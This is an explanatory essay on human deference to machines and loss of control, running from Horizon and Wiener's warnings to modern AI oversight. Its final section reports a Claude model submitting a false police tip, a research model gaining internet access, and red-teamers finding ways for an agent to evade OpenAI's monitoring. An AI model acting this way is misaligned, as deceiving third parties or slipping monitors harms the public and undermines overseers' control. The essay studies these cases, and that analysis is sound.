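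Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, sometimes following its advice on how many hours to wait before replying. A few came back to say they regretted a message because "it wasn't me".

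Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. This is probably an underestimate, since someone who regrets a message has no reason to tell the chatbot. The other rates depend on the classifier, whose ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

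In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains a model on such ratings could accidentally encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may instead reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they don't treat all deference as harmful. A patient can follow a doctor's advice and still act on her own values, and a sailor who uses satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without losing that ability to act on his.

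### Horizon and the law's trust in computers

An institution can also require people to accept a machine's output. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches, and the Post Office required them to make good any shortfall Horizon showed, even though software faults had created some of the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, convicted of stealing about £74,000, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in 2024.

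A legal presumption had made it harder for the defendants to challenge the figures. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales assume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, criticises both the old rule and the presumption that followed it.

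Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have evidence of a computer fault without access to the system. The Post Office had far better access to information about Horizon than the subpostmasters did, and it failed to disclose known faults. The legal presumption that computers work correctly was therefore only part of the cause of the wrongful convictions, since proper disclosure might have allowed defendants to overcome it.

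People can mistake a system's overall reliability for the reliability of a particular result. Suppose an accounting system produces 10,000 monthly balances, of which ten show a false shortfall because of a software fault and ten show a real one because of theft. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but half of the 20 people with shortfalls are innocent. A court therefore can't tell from the system's overall reliability how strongly a particular shortfall points to theft.

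Attempts at reform had not succeeded by the spring of 2026. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the subject in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's record of the Data (Use and Access) Bill shows that Baroness Kidron tried to use it to overturn the presumption in civil and criminal law, but the bill became law that June without the change. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed removing the presumption from criminal law. Her amendment would have required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported the amendment and argued that AI-generated evidence made it more urgent. On 10 March, Parallel Parliament records, a peer questioning the government about changes to court procedure complained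 that the presumption would stay in place.

### The moral crumple zone

The subpostmasters took the blame for errors in a system they had not designed and could not inspect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447.

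This is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. He worried that nobody would deserve the blame for what a learning machine did, while Elish observes that somebody often gets blamed anyway. The recruiter who approved candidates "almost blindly" but was "still the responsible one" could be blamed in this way if the screening proved discriminatory.

The person nearest the machine may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. But American accident investigators also found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

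Rules that require a human to oversee a machine may create more such cases. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this. A language-model agent may ask its user to approve one action after another, until she stops paying close attention to what she approves. If the agent then deletes the wrong files, the record will show that she approved the deletion.

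### Why following the machine can be rational

Refusing to defer can also cause harm. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. A radiologist who ignored the AI would probably have missed some of the additional cancers.

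People may sometimes defer too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, though the trial did not test why they gained so little.

A simple calculation shows when deferring makes sense. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a program answers 92% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

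- The program is right and the doctor wrong in 0.92 × 0.20 = 18.4% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the program wrong in 0.80 × 0.08 = 6.4% of cases.

When the doctor and the program disagree, the program is right about 74% of the time (18.4 / 24.8). A doctor should therefore follow the program unless she has a particular reason to trust her own answer more than usual, such as information from the patient that the program never received.

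In the mammogram experiment, anyone who copied all 40 suggestions would have rated 28 mammograms correctly, or 70%. Judging from their accuracy on right and wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced group followed many wrong suggestions, but they would still have done better by following every suggestion, because they also made mistakes when the suggestion was right.

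### Telling justified reliance from surrender

To judge whether someone relies on a machine sensibly, it is more useful to ask what she would do if it got worse than to count how often she agrees with it. A careful person will usually agree with an accurate machine, so the count can't show whether her reliance is sensible. The question resembles the adaptation test for agents, applied to the person. A radiologist who would keep agreeing with an AI after it began to miss cancers has surrendered her judgement rather than relied on the AI's accuracy, even if the AI is right today.

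A hospital could test how far its doctors defer to a machine by having them record their own answer before they see the machine's, and by occasionally including cases where the machine's suggestion is known to be wrong. It could then measure how often doctors correct their own mistakes after good advice, and how often they keep a right answer after bad advice. Someone who defers to everything will do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Bainbridge's work suggests that doctors will find it harder to keep a right answer if they no longer practise working out answers themselves.

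Individual users often can't judge a machine's accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Each doctor had seen only a few alerts at a time. Doctors can justifiably rely on such a program only if somebody measures its results across many patients and tells them the results. An explanation from the machine is a poor substitute for these measurements. Sánchez finds some evidence that explanations can increase trust without helping people to recognise errors.

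Accuracy justifies deference only on questions that have a correct answer. A program may predict better than a patient how long she will live with or without an operation, and she would be sensible to accept its figures. It is much less clear that a program could assess better than she can whether the extra months are worth the pain. She can take advice on that question too, but she gives up part of her agency if she accepts the answer without asking whether it reflects what she wants. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum went further, arguing that people should keep some judgements for themselves however capable computers become.

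## Arguments that thinking machines could subordinate people

Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that a whole society might lose the ability to stop relying on machines. Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

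In his letter, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which watches had descended from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century. People took the place of natural selection by keeping the machines that served them best. He expected machines to surpass people in power and even in self-control, and to keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines humanity longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but he was serious about work when he wrote that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". For example, a stoker has to shovel coal when the engine needs it, even if that means working all night.

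Butler recommended destroying every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This inference is too quick, because people may be unable to give something up without great harm and still be able to change it easily. They couldn't destroy all their wheat without starving, but hardly anyone concludes that wheat controls them. The stoker also serves the engine's owner. Marx, who called the factory worker an appendage of the machine, would have pointed out that the owner profits from the night's work.

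Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed all the inventions of the previous 271 years. Within the novel, the book that persuaded people to destroy them warns against placing "much trust in the moral sense of any machine". An opponent replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. This reply is convincing for a spade, which moves only when the arm does, but less so for a machine that keeps going by itself.

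### Why a switch may not be enough

Norbert Wiener, who defined purpose as feedback with two co-authors in 1943, thought Butler's warning had become more serious with time because the machines Butler knew supplied only power, while the new ones did some thinking and communicating. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine that learns revises its own way of choosing, so it can find strategies that its makers did not foresee.
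2. It can also act faster than they can understand what it is doing. People may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but "later" could mean years after it has finished the task.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need to know that something is going wrong. Having the power to stop the machine is not enough.
4. Criticism that arrives after the machine has acted therefore gives people no effective control over it, even if the machine is open to criticism in principle.
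5. Meanwhile the machine pursues the purpose that people put into it. If that differs from what they really want, the difference does damage until they notice.

Wiener illustrated the third step with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he falls over because he gets no signals from his legs about their position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch can't use it effectively without timely information.

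His business example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and can sell 60,000. After six months it has about 7.3 million unsold bottles. The loss in such cases is roughly

L = r × (d + u + s)

where r is the damage per day, d the time people take to detect the problem, u the time they take to understand what to do, and s the time they take to stop the machine. The owner could have made s as short as he liked without saving much money, because nearly all of the delay was in d.

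The factory is an odd example of speed, since six months is slow even by human standards. A much older factory could have ruined its owner in the same way if he never visited the warehouse. A faster machine has a larger r, so the same delay does more damage. The formula no longer applies in the worst cases, such as the nuclear war Wiener had in mind, because a single act does all the damage. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If their scoring rules differed from what a country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

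Norbert Wiener concluded that people should be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which ...". He retold W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 on a magic talisman and gets it as compensation from the factory where a machine has just killed his son.

### A program that beat its programmer

Wiener's main evidence that machines could surprise their makers was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. According to Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side.

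The program learned in two ways. It stored positions it had met, along with their scores, so it could later look up a score instead of working it out again. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored position whose score came from looking three moves ahead, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. It could also change the weights.

Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) illustrates how new weights can change a game-playing machine's choice of move. A machine might weight command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2 or 9:4:4. Suppose move A gains one unit of command, while move B gains two units of mobility and one piece. Move A scores higher under the first weights (10 to 8), and move B scores higher under the second (12 to 9).

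| | Score with 10:3:2 | Score with 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 10 | 9 |
| Move B | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

A machine with the first set of weights plays A. If it then analyzes its past games and the second set fits the wins better, it switches to that set and plays B. An opponent who had learned to exploit its tendency to play A can no longer do so, although no programmer programmed the machine to prefer B.

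Samuel gave his program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the right weights for those features. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat him. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

This is an exaggeration. Samuel lost at checkers but kept control of the computer, which he could have unplugged at any point in the game. He was also not an expert player. Wiener later reported that Samuel had practised and learned to win again, though Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, described the program as consistently beating him.

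The program also became more famous than it deserved. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players, although he had never won his state championship. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

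The checkers program supports little of Wiener's argument beyond the first step. It found good moves its author hadn't foreseen, but it took about 30 seconds per move, and its wins harmed no one.

### Intelligence and obedience

Wiener also compared machines with slaves. He took it for granted that slavery is cruel and argued that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also to obey him, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must have directed the actions of their less intelligent owners.

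One objection is that the Greek had purposes of his own, and a machine might have none. Another is that free, intelligent people often obey others. A good lawyer may be much cleverer than her client and still follow instructions.

But part of the argument doesn't depend on the slave's purposes. If the master lets the slave pick which letters need an answer, the slave decides what the master will think about that day, even though the master still gives all the orders. An honest slave who misjudged which letters mattered would still mislead him, and the master, like the recruiter whose AI agent screened applications, would be unlikely to find out.

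Even an obedient assistant who follows the exact words of an order will sometimes do something foolish that the person giving it never intended. If the assistant instead works out what the person meant, the assistant will sometimes depart from those words, and the person has to rely on the assistant's judgement about when to do so. Wiener therefore expected no rest for the owners of mechanical slaves, and wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock".

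### Does a dangerous machine need a will?

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argues that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Unless the machine malfunctions, he writes, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* records that he prefaced this claim with "Wiener to the contrary".

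Wiener had already rejected this slogan in his article, and he answered it again in *God and Golem*. He granted that, in one sense, the designer builds in whatever a machine does, but he argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of it. If Samuel had foreseen everything his program would do, he should have had no trouble beating it.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel argued that machines would not form purposes of their own, but Wiener did not claim in his numbered steps that they would. The owner of the bottle factory set its goal himself. In a draft newspaper article from 1949, quoted by Pessimists Archive, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

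Samuel's own program fits both positions. He fixed one rule in advance, that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and that it would keep getting better at it. As Samuel says, the program's intentions would still be entirely the programmer's. But a sign reversed by mistake would produce a machine that became steadily more skilful at something nobody wanted, which is the danger Wiener described.

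Wiener was partly responsible for the confusion, because he wrote of slaves and of Butler's "dominance of the machine" coming nearer, which suggests a machine that wants to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker has a good objection to that kind of fear. He argues that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", when people's appetite for power comes from natural selection and need not accompany intelligence. The bottle factory has no such appetite, so the objection does not apply to Wiener's main argument.

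They did disagree about whether human understanding would keep up. Burck reports Samuel's view that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than having the intelligence it imitates. However much machines programmed and designed one another, people would first have to show them how, and so would "necessarily be on top". Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

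This reassurance depended on how engineers built machines at the time. In 1959 Samuel himself distinguished two approaches to machine learning. Engineers could train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, or they could build a highly organised program that can learn only certain things. He chose the second because it was much more efficient. Modern language models are closer to the first. Their developers understand the training method but can't explain most of what the trained network does, so they built it without first understanding how to do what it does.

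Samuel didn't change his mind about Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) said Wiener's later writings showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener might have accepted the last point, since he wrote, in a sentence that Pinker quotes with approval, that the machine's danger comes "from what man makes of it".

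### Efficiency that nobody chose

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, described a loss of control that does not require intelligent machines. His book *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, is about "technique", by which he meant any method that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient. Assembly lines, filing systems, psychological tests and advertising campaigns are all techniques in this sense.

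Suppose a hospital compares two appointment systems. One lets a doctor see 40 patients a day and the other 50. A manager orders the second, but Ellul would deny that she chose it, because anyone would have picked the larger number, and a machine could have done so too. Seeing 50 patients a day then requires shorter appointments, which require a standard questionnaire, which requires software to process the answers and staff to run the software. Each step solves a problem that the previous one created. The hospital ends up very different, though nobody decided that it should. In Ellul's terms, technique has selected its own means, and the hospital's aims have adjusted to fit them.

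Decisions made by computer tend to leave out whatever the method doesn't measure. The engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, whose warnings Burck summarises, gave the example of a computer that plots the route of a new highway from physical factors. It may find the cheapest route without accounting for how ugly the highway will be.

But a method is the most efficient only by some measure, and people choose the measure. If the hospital counted correct diagnoses instead of appointments, the other system might be the more efficient one. The history of machine tools also counts against Ellul's argument. Air Force money and managers' wish for authority helped numerical control prevail over record-playback, and British and German firms organised the same machines differently. Societies sometimes refuse a technique altogether. Many countries, for example, ban human cloning.

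Ellul could answer that refusals are rare when a rival would gain by going ahead. A hospital that keeps its longer appointments may lose its funding to one that doesn't. This answer makes the thesis more defensible but also changes it, because the cause is now competition, which people can sometimes limit by agreement. Ellul denied that he was a fatalist and said he was describing what would happen if people didn't resist.

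### ELIZA and the decisions people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, concluded from his experience with a program he had written that people should keep some judgements for themselves. In 1966, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he published ELIZA, which could imitate a psychotherapist by searching the user's sentence for keywords and rearranging the words around them. If someone typed that she was unhappy, the program found the words "I am" and put whatever followed them after "How long have you been", without representing unhappiness in any way. If it found no keyword, it went back to something she had mentioned earlier or produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

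People confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that such a system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. This alarmed Weizenbaum more than his secretary's reaction, because psychiatrists were supposed to know what therapy involved.

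In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement. A program may be able to calculate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but a judge must also decide how much that risk should count against the harm that prison would do to the offender's children. Weizenbaum argued that people make such judgements by drawing on their experience of human life, including childhood, illness and loss, and that much of this experience can't be put into words. He also held that computers ought not to do some things, even if they can.

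He added a point close to Wiener's. Institutions relied on large systems that many programmers had built over many years and that no single person understood any more. The people nominally in charge could neither explain the systems' results nor safely change their rules.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" and grouped it with Ellul's attack on science. He stood by his question, as long as it meant what people could *eventually* tell a computer, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse.

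McCarthy has the stronger argument about what machines can do. ELIZA is good evidence that people are quick to credit a machine with understanding, but we can't infer the limits of other programs from its simple rules. Language models, which never had a childhood, can now discuss grief or a criminal sentence in detail.

But his question doesn't address Weizenbaum's other claim. A neighbour might know everything relevant about a couple's marriage and still have no right to decide whether it should end. Similarly, a defendant may be owed a decision from someone who can be held accountable for it, however well a program predicts. The complaint about vagueness is still fair, because Weizenbaum gives no clear test for which decisions belong on his list. Criminal sentencing seems a strong candidate, but therapy is a weaker one, because a patient who knows she is talking to a program and gets better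 doesn't seem to have been wronged.

### When institutions no longer need people

Weizenbaum asked people to refuse certain uses of computers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence through many small, sensible decisions, none of which would seem worth refusing. They do not assume that any machine seeks power.

People can influence institutions directly, by voting, buying and suing. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise a second reason why institutions serve people, which is that they need them:

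- Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and the wages allow people to decide what firms produce. If machines do the work, more of the demand may come from other firms and from the owners of machines.
- States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or desert. A government that gets its taxes from automated companies and keeps order with automated forces has less to fear from its citizens.
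- Cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on, so ideas that ruin everyone who holds them tend to die out. If machines produce and spread most of the ideas, that check becomes weaker.

Suppose a state collects 80% of its tax revenue from wages. A month-long general strike costs it most of a month's revenue. If the share from wages falls to 10% and machines keep working, the same strike costs it a tenth of a month's revenue. Workers still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to negotiate with them.

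The three changes can also reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying and persuasive material against laws that would slow automation. As people lose economic influence, they become less able to use politics to regain it.

Competition is central to these arguments because it can push companies to hand decisions to machines. Once a machine decides better than people, or nearly as well at a fraction of the cost, a company that insists on human decisions is in danger. In 1964 Burck expected competition to have the opposite effect and protect business from overreliance on computers, because a company that left its important decisions to a machine would be at the mercy of smarter competitors. His argument holds only as long as the machine decides worse than the people it replaces.

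Institutions already look after some people they don't need, but that doesn't tell us what would happen if hardly anyone was needed. Pensioners produce little and still receive pensions, healthcare and attention from politicians. However, they vote in states that depend on their children's work, and most of them once worked themselves.

Countries that rely on oil revenue come closer, because their governments need little tax from their citizens. Many are autocracies. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one and saves much of the money in a public fund. Strong institutions can apparently survive when the state comes to depend less on its taxpayers, at least if the institutions existed beforehand. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers, so it is not a full test of the argument either.

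Another reply is that machines might strengthen people's position. If everyone had a capable and loyal assistant, it could explain new laws, expose lobbying and help voters to organise. This would be a gain, but loyalty to individuals doesn't solve the problem of competition. Each company's assistant might correctly advise replacing staff before rivals did, and the combined result could be one that nobody wanted.

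In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute the pace. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which suggests institutions will keep needing people for some time. If they are right, voters and legislators will be able to see the changes coming and respond.

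This is a better reply to forecasts of sudden collapse than to Kulveit and colleagues, who expected the process to be gradual. Extra time helps only if people use it to respond, and the firms and officials who would have to act are often the ones who gain from automation. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since Kapoor and his co-authors also call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. They differ mainly over whether institutions' own incentives will work against reform.

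### How fast can people intervene now?

Wiener's speed condition can be checked more directly by looking at the companies that build the most capable systems. He wrote in *God and Golem* that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over control. In terms of the bottle factory formula, these companies have made the time needed to stop a machine very short, but have had more trouble with the time needed to detect a problem.

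OpenAI (November 2026) reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

A halt order is useful only once somebody knows there is a reason to give it. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (Fortune, October 2026) reports that it took two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, about 150,000 times as long as 35 seconds. The two figures come from different companies, and the tip did little harm because the site marked it as spam, but a faster switch would have made no difference in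 this case.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such blind spots at OpenAI. It reported in "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (October 2026) that two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's monitoring, and that no one was monitoring OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI states in "How we detect frontier model misalignment" (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Wiener had warned that failsafe devices are useful against dangers people already understand but of little value against those they haven't recognised, as these gaps were before METR's tests.

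"Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is evidence against the idea that AI development no longer needs people. It is weaker evidence that people effectively control the work, because a person can contribute to a change, or approve it, without understanding all of it. The remaining 12% may or may not be trivial corrections.

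In some fields a machine can now do the criticising that Wiener assumed people would have to do, and can do it at machine speed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided the approach, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading a line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

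This is an exception to Wiener's second and fourth steps, since people could rely on the result before they understood it. It works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof. Nobody can define an agent's good behavior on a company's network that precisely, so an automatic monitor there checks for signs of trouble that its designers thought of. Someone has to check the monitor, just as Bainbridge's plant operators needed somebody to notice when the alarm failed.

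The other way to meet Wiener's condition is to give people more time. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The false tip in Philadelphia took about 60 days to detect and report.
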